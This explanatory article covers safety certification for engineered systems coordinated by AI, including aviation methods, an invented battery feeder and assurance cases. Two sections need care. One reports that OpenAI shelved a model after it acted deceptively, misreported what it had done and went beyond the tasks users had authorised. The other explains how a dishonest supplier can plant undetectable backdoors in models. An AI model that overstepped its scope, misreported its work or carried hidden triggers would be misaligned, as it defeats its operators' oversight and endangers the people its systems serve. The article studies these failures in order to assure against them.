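# Certifying the Safety of Engineered Systems Coordinated by AI

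## AI-coordinated systems and how engineered systems are certified

Safety certification is an authorised body's formal decision to permit the use of a system under stated conditions. Aircraft, railway signalling and nuclear shutdown systems go through some form of it before they enter service. Engineers developed its methods for parts whose workings they can explain, and companies and researchers now also use artificial intelligence to direct groups of such parts. An AI-coordinated system is an engineered system in which an AI component decides which other components act, when, and with what settings. This component is called the coordinator, or the orchestrator in much of the literature. Certifying the whole system requires showing before deployment that it does what its designers intend and nothing else that matters.

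### Perceiving, controlling and coordinating

Many machines contain AI without being AI-coordinated. Some AI only perceives. The models in Amazon's Sparrow robot arm, for example, recognise hundreds of millions of different products, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). A mistake by this kind of AI is a wrong description, which does harm only when some other part acts on it. Other AI controls a single device. The newest version of Proteus, a low wheeled robot that moves carts, takes a task in plain language and works out its own route and timing. It is still in laboratory pilots, and use in Europe is planned for the first half of 2027, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*.

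Coordination adds another kind of failure, in which every device can correctly carry out a reasonable command while their combined actions cause damage. Whether something counts as a coordinated system or a single device depends on where one draws its boundary, since a robot is itself a set of motors. For certification, the useful test is whether the parts under command could together cause harm that none could cause alone.

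The largest working example is in warehouses. Amazon runs more than a million robots, and a set of AI models named DeepFleet directs their traffic through narrow aisles. The company claims this cuts travel time by 10%, according to Infobae. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes how Amazon's researchers trained the models on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots and compared four designs on prediction tasks. Predicting traffic well helps with routing but is weak evidence about rare collisions. Another Amazon system, Blue Jay, coordinated several robot arms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it in October 2025, but Amazon no longer uses it in operations, according to a February 2026 update to the same page.

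Electricity grids are at an earlier stage, but there is clear pressure to automate them. The number of balancing instructions in the control room of Britain's system operator rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). Researchers have responded with agents built on large language models, AI systems that generate text and can also select and call other software. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes one built for the Greek transmission network. The language model selects analysis tools and their settings. Conventional software then runs the calculations on a digital twin, a computer model of the grid fed with measurements, and a separate layer blocks any action with side effects until a human operator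 approves it. The assistant succeeded at 93.7% of its tasks over 590 benchmark runs.

Most comparable work stays further from live equipment. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a language model to run the simulations that a utility needs before it connects a new plant. One agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) looks for remedies when a simulated network breaks its operating limits after losing a component; it repaired 17 of 39 cases. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for AI tools to manage grid operations. However, *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), which draws on more than 80 survey responses and 40 expert interviews, describes autonomous operation as "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". The UK government expects AI to support human decisions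 in the near term, and treats agents that coordinate batteries, generators and demand by themselves as a scenario for exploring the future.

Supervisory control lies between advice and full autonomy. A slow supervisor changes the goals and limits of a fast conventional controller, which still does the second-by-second work. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes this with a control law, simplified here to u = κ(x; θ), where x is the measured state of the equipment, u is the command sent to it, and θ is a set of parameters. The language model revises θ every few seconds or minutes, while the inner loop recomputes u within milliseconds. If the model is late or unreachable, the controller keeps using the old θ. Industry favours similar caution. Yggdrasil, a North Sea oil and gas development, will be run from an onshore control room in Stavanger, and starting such a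 field means bringing pumps and compressors up in a precise sequence. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck* argues that AI in such plants should work alongside deterministic control logic, with final authority left to human operators.

### An invented feeder

A small invented example gives the vocabulary something to hold on to. A feeder is the local line that carries electricity from a substation to a few streets. This one has ten batteries along it and one switch that connects or disconnects a stretch of line. A language-model coordinator decides which batteries export power and when the switch opens or closes. Engineers state voltage as a multiple of its nominal value. The feeder starts at 1.02, each exporting battery adds 0.02, and the voltage must not exceed 1.10. With n batteries exporting,

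V = 1.02 + 0.02n.

Four batteries bring the voltage to 1.10, exactly the limit; a fifth takes it to 1.12, and all ten to 1.22. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which batteries export, of which 386 respect the limit and 638 break it. In all 638 each battery may be in perfect order. (On a real feeder the rise per battery varies with its place on the line and with the load; the constant step keeps the arithmetic visible.)

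The feeder has two hazards. Overvoltage can damage appliances and equipment, and closing the switch while a repair crew is on the line can kill crew members.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm in some conditions of its surroundings. The definition includes the surroundings because the same state can be useful at other times. In the crew case, a closed switch gives customers the power they want, but it is dangerous when somebody is working on the wire. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a rare electrocution can be a greater risk than frequent, slightly excessive voltage.

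A *fault* is a defect inside the system, and a *failure* is behaviour that departs from what the system should do. If the coordinator's records omit battery 7, the omission is a fault, and it may go unnoticed for months. When four batteries, including battery 7, are later exporting, the coordinator counts only three and orders one more to export. That order is the failure, and the resulting 1.12 is the hazard.

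The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes *verification*, which is checking whether engineers built the system correctly, from *validation*, which is checking whether they built the right system. An engineer could verify beyond doubt that the coordinator never lets more than four batteries export. But if rooftop solar panels have raised the starting voltage to 1.04, four batteries give 1.12, and the verified rule permits the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but that stating a system's assumptions about its environment is often the most error-prone part of the job.

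Those assumptions belong in the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system is designed and permitted to operate. For the feeder, these would include a starting voltage no higher than 1.02. Writing the condition down helps only if something can detect when it no longer holds. The National Academies give the example of a car cleared to drive itself on motorways in good weather. If the car uses a learned vision component to detect fog, that component's errors can lead to wrong decisions about whether the car should be driving itself at all.

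### How an aircraft earns its certificate

Civil aviation is the usual model because its safety record is so good. Certification starts with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what happens if each one stops, works incorrectly or activates without a command. For example, the thrust reverser redirects engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it fails to deploy on a long, dry runway, the crew brakes harder, but if it deploys in flight, the aircraft may crash. Regulators' guidance sorts such failures into five severity classes. The class determines how improbable the failure must be and which assurance level, A to E, applies to the software that could cause it.

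| Severity class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour must be below | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board; large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
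| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The probabilities suit hardware, which wears out at rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and its level sets how much evidence the developer must produce, from none at level E to the full programme at level A. The level does not estimate how often the software fails.

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes that programme as a chain of steps. Safety analysis and functional requirements produce a specification, which ideally relates inputs to outputs precisely, in the form "if condition ψ holds when the program starts, then condition φ holds when it finishes". The analysis also produces a fault model, which lists the faults the aircraft must survive, and designers add redundant equipment to match it. At each refinement, from requirement to design to code, the developer has to show which earlier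 requirement each item serves. Reviewers can trace these links in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code that serves no requirement, which could cause unintended behaviour. Current proposals for certification in the United States, called the Overarching Properties, restate these duties as three general properties.

Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the aviation guideline DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must make every decision in the program come out both ways, make every condition within a decision take both true and false values, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a thrust reverser deploys only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough: one with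 both conditions true, and two with only one condition true, a different one each time. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the last two tests would expose the mistake.

The figure of one in a billion comes from the requirement that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that nobody expects one "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the aircraft of one modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about an hour and a half each. That gives 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁹ flight hours, and so a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. In their guidance, regulators derive the same figure from accident history. Serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which leaves 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The regulators divide this among a hundred catastrophic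 failure conditions, a number assumed by convention, so the target of 10⁻⁹ applies to each condition separately.

### The premise, and where learning breaks it

Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing alone, because it would take about a billion hours. Most of the confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Bloomfield and Rushby identify this understanding as the central tenet of the approach. To keep it achievable, engineers keep the critical parts small and isolate them from the rest. In avionics code they avoid recursion and dynamic memory allocation, which make a program's behaviour harder to bound.

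A learned component gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. The certification chain therefore fails at its first link, the specification. Goodloe asks what could specify a hummingbird, for a program that sorts pictures of birds, other than gigabytes of pictures. The National Academies add that a specification made of data is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the component behaving smoothly between the examples it has seen. Tracing fails as well, because no particular weight serves a particular requirement. Test coverage is little help, since, as Goodloe observes, a tester can easily activate every neuron in a network and learn little. Du and Chan stress that language models can also produce different outputs from the same prompt, so a model that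 passes a test once may later fail it. The Greek grid assistant failed one of its sixteen tasks. That is not a rate per hour, and a failed task there need not be dangerous, but it is hard to see how anyone could get from a figure like that to 10⁻⁹ by relying on the model itself.

Regulators certify machines and license people, but an AI coordinator is a machine that can take over work society has so far controlled by examining the people who do it. In a grid control room, for example, certified human operators make the switching decisions. Some researchers therefore propose licensing the AI. Goodloe finds the idea reasonable but far from ready, because a licence also depends on minimum ages, apprenticeships and a mentor's judgement of how a candidate copes with a crisis, and nobody knows how to specify what these requirements add.

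Bloomfield and Rushby describe two broad approaches, with a continuum between them. Engineers can collect evidence that the learned component is itself trustworthy, or they can trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the second. Goodloe traces the problem more narrowly to the missing specification. Where engineers know how to build a function by conventional means, as with systems that warn pilots of a collision, they can specify precisely what a learned version must do and check it. The feeder's coordinator has some duties that can be specified this way and some that can't. A programmer could check in one line of code that no more than four batteries are exporting, but nobody has a specification for restoring supply sensibly after a storm, which is the reason for wanting a language model in the first place.

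## What "does what is intended and nothing else" means

A claim that a system does what its designers intend and nothing else may be false because the designers wrote down the wrong goal, built something that misses the goal, or built something that meets it but also does harm the goal didn't cover. Evidence that rules out one of these failures does little to rule out the others. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened specialists who turned these three concerns into the Overarching Properties.

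### Three properties

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the group's definitions, which amount to this:

- *Intent*: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- *Correctness*: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: if the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

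The *desired behaviour* consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The *defined intended behaviour* is the record of these needs and constraints, typically a set of requirements. *Foreseeable operating conditions* include every known condition, normal or abnormal, inside the product or around it. An impact is *unacceptable* if it compromises the safety assessment, which ranks the hazards and shows that the design meets the resulting targets.

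Intent therefore compares a document with what people want (validation), while Correctness compares a product with the document (verification).

Holloway assumes, but does not claim to have shown, that a product with all three properties deserves approval. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has the properties but that regulators should still refuse, and by 2019 nobody had described one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a defender can reply that any flaw a doubter names is a need missing from the record or an unacceptable impact, so the product lacked one of the properties. The definitions are therefore hard to refute, and the main difficulty is showing that a given product has the properties.

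In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway set out to correct several ways engineers have misread the properties. The properties restate the aims of existing standards rather than adding new principles. They also apply outside aviation. Daw and Holloway count four passages in the official text that are specific to aviation, such as a definition that refers to the aircraft and its occupants, and they find counterparts of all three properties in standards for cars, railways and medical devices. A grid company could apply the properties to a feeder after rewriting those passages.

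The properties are also distinct from familiar qualities of a machine-learning model, such as generalisation, which is its ability to handle inputs that were absent from its training. The performance that stakeholders need on such inputs belongs to Intent, and the tests that measure it belong to Correctness. In many applications nobody can bound the inputs, so even when the test scores are good, the developer must explain, under Innocuity, why the system stays safe when an input lies outside everything the testers tried.

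Under an established standard, industry and regulators have already agreed on the objectives, and an applicant negotiates only how to meet them. No such agreement exists for a novel system, so the applicant cannot treat the properties as a checklist. The applicant must also propose the objectives and argue that they are enough, usually in an assurance case.

Daw and Holloway answer the criticism that the properties are too abstract with fourteen case studies, five of them involving machine learning. They conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully, but the machine-learning results are more mixed. In one case, the developers of a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because their data did not represent real operation well enough.

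### Required, permitted and forbidden

Taken literally, "nothing else" would disqualify every physical machine. A battery that exports power also warms up, and a switch makes a noise when it closes. Software does extra things too, and Holloway gives two reasons for tolerating them. The first is that developers reuse existing components that do more than a new product needs. The second is that design decisions create *derived requirements*, which don't trace back to any higher requirement. For example, an engineer on the feeder might decide that the coordinator contacts each battery every ten seconds. No customer asked for that interval, but the system has to use one.

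Sets make the workable claim exact. Let a *behaviour* be a pair: a situation, and an effect that the system produces in it. Let R be the set of required behaviours, F the set of forbidden ones and P the permitted ones, which are neither. Let A be the behaviours that the system actually shows. The literal claim is A = R. The workable claim is

R ⊆ A and A ∩ F = ∅.

The system does everything it must, and nothing it does is forbidden. Anything else it does falls in P. Both conditions matter, because a coordinator that leaves every battery idle and the switch open holds the voltage at 1.02 and never electrocutes anyone, but it is useless. The claim also assumes that R and F do not overlap. If the rules require the switch to be closed for the customers and open for the repair crew at the same time, no system can comply with them.

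Engineers never have these sets in full, only written versions of them. Intent is the claim that the written versions match the real ones. Formal verification is mathematical proof about a model of the system. At best, it can show that the modelled behaviours avoid the forbidden ones on the written list, so it does not cover harms that nobody wrote down.

A specification is limited by which quantities it mentions, as well as by how few requirements it lists. Let h be a complete history of the system, and let π(h) be what remains after deleting every quantity that the specification does not mention. If two histories h and h′ have π(h) = π(h′), then every statement in the specification's terms is true of both or false of both. No proof from that specification can therefore distinguish h from h′, even if one is harmless and the other ruinous.

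### Three properties for the feeder

For the invented feeder, the properties might read as follows.

| Property | What it means for the feeder | One way to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written rules capture what customers, battery owners, the grid company and regulators want: voltage at most 1.10, switch open while a crew is on the line, supply back as soon as those two rules allow | The rules leave out the crew |
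| Correctness | The coordinator and its equipment follow the rules for starting voltages up to 1.02, including when a battery stops responding | A fifth battery exports |
| Innocuity | Whatever else the coordinator can do leaves the safety assessment intact | The language model can also write and run code, and changes a battery's protection settings |

Suppose the streets need the equivalent of ten full battery discharges a day, and each battery survives 6,000 of them (more invented figures). A coordinator that rotates the work gives each battery one discharge a day on average, and the batteries last about 16 years. Another coordinator always uses batteries 1 to 4, which each discharge 2.5 times a day and wear out after 2,400 days, or about six and a half years. In both cases four batteries export at a time, so the voltage never passes 1.10. The written rules cover voltage, the switch, the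 crew and supply, and the two histories can be identical in all four respects, so a proof that the coordinator follows the rules is equally valid for both.

How to classify this failure depends on what the batteries are for. If the safety assessment depends on them to power a clinic during an outage, the wear compromises the assessment and the feeder lacks Innocuity. If early replacement only costs money, the assessment still holds, but the feeder lacks Intent if the owners had said they wanted long-lived batteries. If they never thought of wear, Intent is formally satisfied, because the desired behaviour includes only what stakeholders express. Holloway lists stakeholders' knowledge among the assumptions that an applicant may state without justifying, in line with long practice in aviation. That practice has worked well for aircraft, but the assumption is generous for a kind of machine that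 nobody has operated before.

A specification can be complete in two senses, and only the first can be checked mechanically. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes a requirements analysis that includes internal completeness, which roughly means that the rules leave no case undecided. The feeder has 1,024 battery combinations, two switch positions and a crew that is either present or absent, so a computer can check that the rules give a verdict in all 4,096 cases. The second sense is that the specification covers everything people care about, and there is no full list of those things to check against. Engineers look for missing ones by analysing hazards, questioning everyone the system affects and studying past incidents. Once somebody has noticed the battery wear, it is easy to add a count of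 discharges to the specification and a rule of at most two a day per battery. A new proof can then include wear, but it still leaves out other concerns, such as the noise of cooling fans at night.

### Unintended functions in code and in weights

In conventional software, tracing and structural (test) coverage can both expose functions that nobody asked for. Suppose a battery's control program contains a line left over from factory testing that ignores the voltage limit if the maintenance code is 7391. A reviewer who traces each line back to a requirement finds none for this one. Coverage measurement also reveals the line, because no test written from the requirements enters 7391, so the line never runs. The developer then has to explain whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should be removed. Both methods work because the unwanted function is in an identifiable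 part of the program, and a reviewer can ask what that part is for.

Neither method works well for learned components. Agogino and colleagues find that engineers cannot readily trace the general requirements to the training data for tasks such as perception. In *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, Wasson and Holloway (2022) likewise consider structural coverage and requirements-based tests less meaningful, or inapplicable, for a subsystem that relies on machine learning.

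The reason is visible even in the tiny network that Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied for the FAA in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. It takes in 128 brightness values, passes them through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, and outputs two numbers. If every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, the network has 2,290 adjustable numbers. Almost any of them can affect both outputs for almost any image, so an individual number can't usefully be traced to a particular requirement. Coverage fails because the program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single image exercises nearly all of it. Measured coverage can therefore approach 100% after one test, regardless of the values of the adjustable numbers.

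### A runway network at the highest level

Paul and colleagues, from companies of the former General Electric, designed a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of the runway after touchdown. They assumed software level A, because a failure could be catastrophic. Cameras on the nose and on each wing feed three perception units. Each unit has an input filter, which rejects images unlike the training data, and a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (d) and its angle to it (θ). A flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. A human can override it in only one of the design's two versions.

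The network already existed, and its makers had trained it on 179,327 flight-simulator images, all taken from a camera on the right wing of one type of Cessna on one runway. On test images, the combined squared error of its two outputs was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight conditions and 15.7 at night. Paul and colleagues used the network to try out a method of argument and did not present it as ready for use in an aircraft.

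The analysis covers failure conditions at several levels. The whole system can lose lateral steering or steer incorrectly, and the perception units can fail to deliver correction data or deliver hazardously misleading data. All four conditions count as catastrophic. Within a unit, the network can give wrong estimates because its training data lacked ordinary disturbances such as noise or tilt. The filter can also reject the images after a change of sensor, so the unit produces no estimate.

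The hardest condition to classify was a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen image. Some of these errors are inevitable, and Paul and colleagues call them acceptable behaviour for a model, but they still classify them as failure conditions whenever they can contribute to a failure at a higher level of the system. This seems right, because an error can send the aircraft off the runway even when it is statistically excusable.

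Each property then gets an argument, which consists of a claim and the premises that engineers must support with evidence:

- For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the development data must suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples.
- For Correctness, engineers must show that the training process was sound and that the network meets its requirements. They check it once after training and again on the target hardware, with data kept logically separate from the development data.
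- For Innocuity, they must identify every failure condition of the component and mitigate each one, through a requirement on the component itself or on a component downstream of it.

The downstream option is there because the perception unit cannot detect its own mistakes on new images, where it has nothing to compare its estimates with. The flight management system receives three estimates and can compare them. Paul and colleagues therefore require it to announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

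This moves the problem to a better place without fully solving it. If the units contain the same network, they may make the same mistake and agree on it, in which case the rule produces no announcement. When it does produce one, the aircraft has exchanged incorrect steering for a loss of steering, which the study's own assessment also rates as catastrophic. A pilot who can take over makes the exchange worthwhile. In the version without a pilot, somebody still has to say what happens next. (Paul and colleagues describe the triple arrangement as a simple notional example, so the details matter less than the pattern.)

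The Innocuity argument has a more basic weakness. Its premises are that engineers have identified every failure condition of the component and that every identified condition has a mitigation. It follows that every failure condition has a mitigation. The logic is valid, but Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that the first premise is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments, and they say that their own list is not exhaustive. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the known failure conditions have mitigations. The premise also contains most of what Innocuity was supposed to establish, since Paul and colleagues define a failure condition as anything in the component that can contribute to an unacceptable impact.

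Conventional safety assessments don't come with a proof of completeness either, but their engineers can at least support the claim with an understanding of how each part works. The runway network has a different advantage in that it can affect the aircraft only through two numbers. These can be missing, late or wrong, and the designers of the flight management system can prepare for each case without knowing every cause. So completeness may be attainable at a narrow interface even though it isn't inside the network. Engineers would still have to show how often the numbers are wrong, and Paul and colleagues leave open how anyone could quantify failure probabilities for a network as engineers do for a traditional sensor.

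### A function hidden on purpose

The unwanted functions discussed so far were accidental. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest supplier could hide in a model. A *backdoor* is a secret way to make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses while it behaves normally on all others.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Let N be an honestly trained model. The supplier instead delivers N′, which checks whether the least significant digits of the input x contain a valid signature for the rest of x. If they do, N′ gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same output as N. On the feeder, the signature could sit in the last digits of a few hundred meter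 readings, where it would look like noise.

Someone who can only run the two models cannot feasibly find an input on which their outputs differ, because that would require forging a signature. If a forgery takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, a laboratory that tries a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years. Testing therefore can't feasibly expose this version, but an inspector who can read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

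A second construction also defeats inspection, but for a narrower class of models, those trained by a method that starts from randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the method on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient procedure can distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering, assuming that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

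This is close to the worst case for Innocuity, because some behaviour lies in both A and F, and a certifier with limited computing power cannot find it. The runway study's Intent premise, that the data contain no malicious samples, would not help, because the data in the second attack are clean. However, the theorem concerns a supplier who sets out to deceive, and it does not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. The result for full inspection also covered simple kinds of model, very different from the large language models that might coordinate a feeder.

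*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to more general networks that the supplier has scrambled with strong cryptography, as a firm might do to protect trade secrets. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x, the user can pick a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract to get f(x). The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. Repeating this with fresh random values and taking the majority answer corrects occasional errors. The method requires the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one for restoring supply after a storm.

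A more general defence is to control how the supplier makes the model. If the customer provides the random numbers and can check that the supplier used them in an agreed training procedure, the supplier can no longer carry out the second attack. This fits the Overarching Properties reasonably well, since Daw and Holloway allow a developer to demonstrate them through the development process as well as the behaviour of the finished system.

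### An agent that exceeds its scope

An AI agent can also openly do unwanted things while pursuing the goal its user gave it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even where that could be unsafe.

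These press accounts draw on a single Wall Street Journal report and give no rates. The decision was a company's judgement about its own product, which falls far short of certification. The case is still useful because the model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

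Less laziness puts more of R in A, but the overreach puts more of F there too. With a conventional controller, engineers choose the methods and can review each one. An agent chooses its own methods, and the persistence that gets it past an obstacle can also get it past a limit that nobody specified. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to look for the root cause, use rewards to train for the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Such rewards may well make overreach rarer, but they do not give a certifier a list of what the agent might still do, and an agent that misreports its actions is a poor source for that list.

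Suppose the feeder's coordinator is told to restore supply after a storm, and it can reach a switch on the neighbouring feeder through the same network. Closing that switch would restore supply, but a crew may be working on the neighbouring feeder. No rule forbids closing it, because whoever wrote the rules was thinking of only one feeder.

Engineers can prevent this by listing the commands that the coordinator may give and forbidding all others, with separate software (a runtime guard) to enforce the list. The coordinator could then set only ten batteries and one switch, which makes 2,048 possible commands, and could not operate the neighbour's switch. It could still wear out the batteries, because every command in the schedule that ruins them is on the list. At one command a minute, there are about 10⁴⁷⁶⁸ possible day-long schedules of permitted commands.

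## Assurance cases, the written argument that a system is safe

An applicant defends a novel system with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Requirements for an argument in addition to test reports date from the 1970s, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) in *Assurance 2.0*. In the 1990s, engineers began to divide the argument into explicit steps. Standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste now recommend assurance cases, as *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*.

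### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something somebody observed or did, such as a test result or an inspection. An *argument* is the reasoning from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims (subclaims) to a larger one. The *context* specifies what the words in a claim refer to, and an *assumption* is a statement the author relies on without supporting it in the case.

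The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), draws a case as a tree. A rectangle at the top holds the main claim, which GSN calls a goal. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, the argument that divides the goal into smaller goals. Circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Arrows with solid heads link each item to its support, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. A goal without support is easy to spot in the tree but can get lost among cross-references in prose, although drawing the tree does not improve the reasoning itself.

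This is a first attempt at a case for the feeder's crew hazard, with every detail invented. The top claim is that the switch stays open while a repair crew is on the line. As context, a crew counts as on the line from when its first member touches the line until its last member has left. One assumption is that an open switch leaves that stretch of line dead, which would be false if any of the ten batteries could feed it from the far side. The strategy is to follow the chain from the crew to the switch.

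| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The coordinator's work register lists the crew for as long as it is on the line | An audit of 200 past jobs, in which the register always matched the crews' own logs |
| The coordinator sends no command to close the switch while the register lists a crew | 1,000 simulated storms with a crew listed and no such command |
| The switch closes only when the coordinator commands it | The circuit diagram, and bench tests that include a loss of power |

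### Assurance 2.0

An argument step is *deductive* if the truth of its subclaims guarantees the claim above them, and *inductive* if it only makes that claim more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that steps in current cases are often inductive. In their stricter method, Assurance 2.0, steps should be deductive wherever possible, and the author should openly acknowledge the gap where they are not. While a design is still changing, the author can fill a gap with a placeholder claim, "something missing here", which has no evidence and so keeps the gap visible.

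Testing the feeder case means looking for situations in which all three subclaims are true and the switch is closed anyway, and there are at least two. The switch may have been closed already when the crew arrived. Or the coordinator may have sent a close command a minute before the register listed the crew, and a congested network delivered it a minute after. The top claim follows if the case adds two subclaims, that the switch is open when work begins and that old commands expire before anyone touches the line.

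The missing premise is often a *side claim*, which justifies the reasoning step. For example, if an argument deals with a list of hazards one at a time, the side claim is that the list is complete. Deduction therefore moves uncertainty into the premises rather than removing it, as in the Innocuity argument of the runway study. This helps because the doubt becomes a written statement that a reviewer can challenge.

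Some researchers think this standard fits AI badly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that evidence about AI is often statistical or comparative, so safety arguments tend to become more inductive. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept premises that are plausible rather than certain, and a premise can itself state a probability. They object to unmarked leaps in the reasoning.

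One such leap is from a measurement to a useful claim. On the feeder, the measurement is 1,000 simulated storms without a close command, and the useful claim is that the coordinator will not send one during real work. Assurance 2.0 requires an explicit *theory* to connect them, which here would explain why the simulated storms can stand in for real ones. Engineers write the theory separately from the case, so that specialists can review it once and others can reuse it. Conventional software has such theories, for example about what a given level of test coverage shows. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that current AI evaluations lack them and concludes that random tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) provide very low confidence.

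Evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its negation. Let c be the claim that the coordinator never sends a close command while the register lists a crew, and let e be the clean result in 1,000 simulated storms. One measure of the weight of e, devised by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | ¬c) its probability if the claim is false. If c is true, the clean result is certain, so P(e | c) = 1. Suppose that the likeliest flaw shows up only when messages arrive late, and that the simulator always delivers them on time. A flawed coordinator might then pass with probability 0.95, and the weight is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.03. If the testers delay messages at random, and a flawed coordinator passes with probability only 0.05, the weight rises to 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90.

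The probability of the claim after the test is a less reliable guide. A team that was 90% sure beforehand will be 90.5% sure after the weak test and 99.4% sure after the strong one. The 90.5% sounds respectable, although the weak test contributed almost nothing. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgements of low, medium and high over exact figures, because the main benefit is making somebody ask how a bad system would have performed.

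### Looking for defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, while a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a reviewer notices that all 200 audited jobs took place in ordinary weather. This undercuts the audit as evidence about storms. The reviewer then finds a log showing that when a storm brought down the mobile network last winter, a crew worked for 40 minutes before the register listed them. This rebuts the first subclaim, and further audits cannot make it true.

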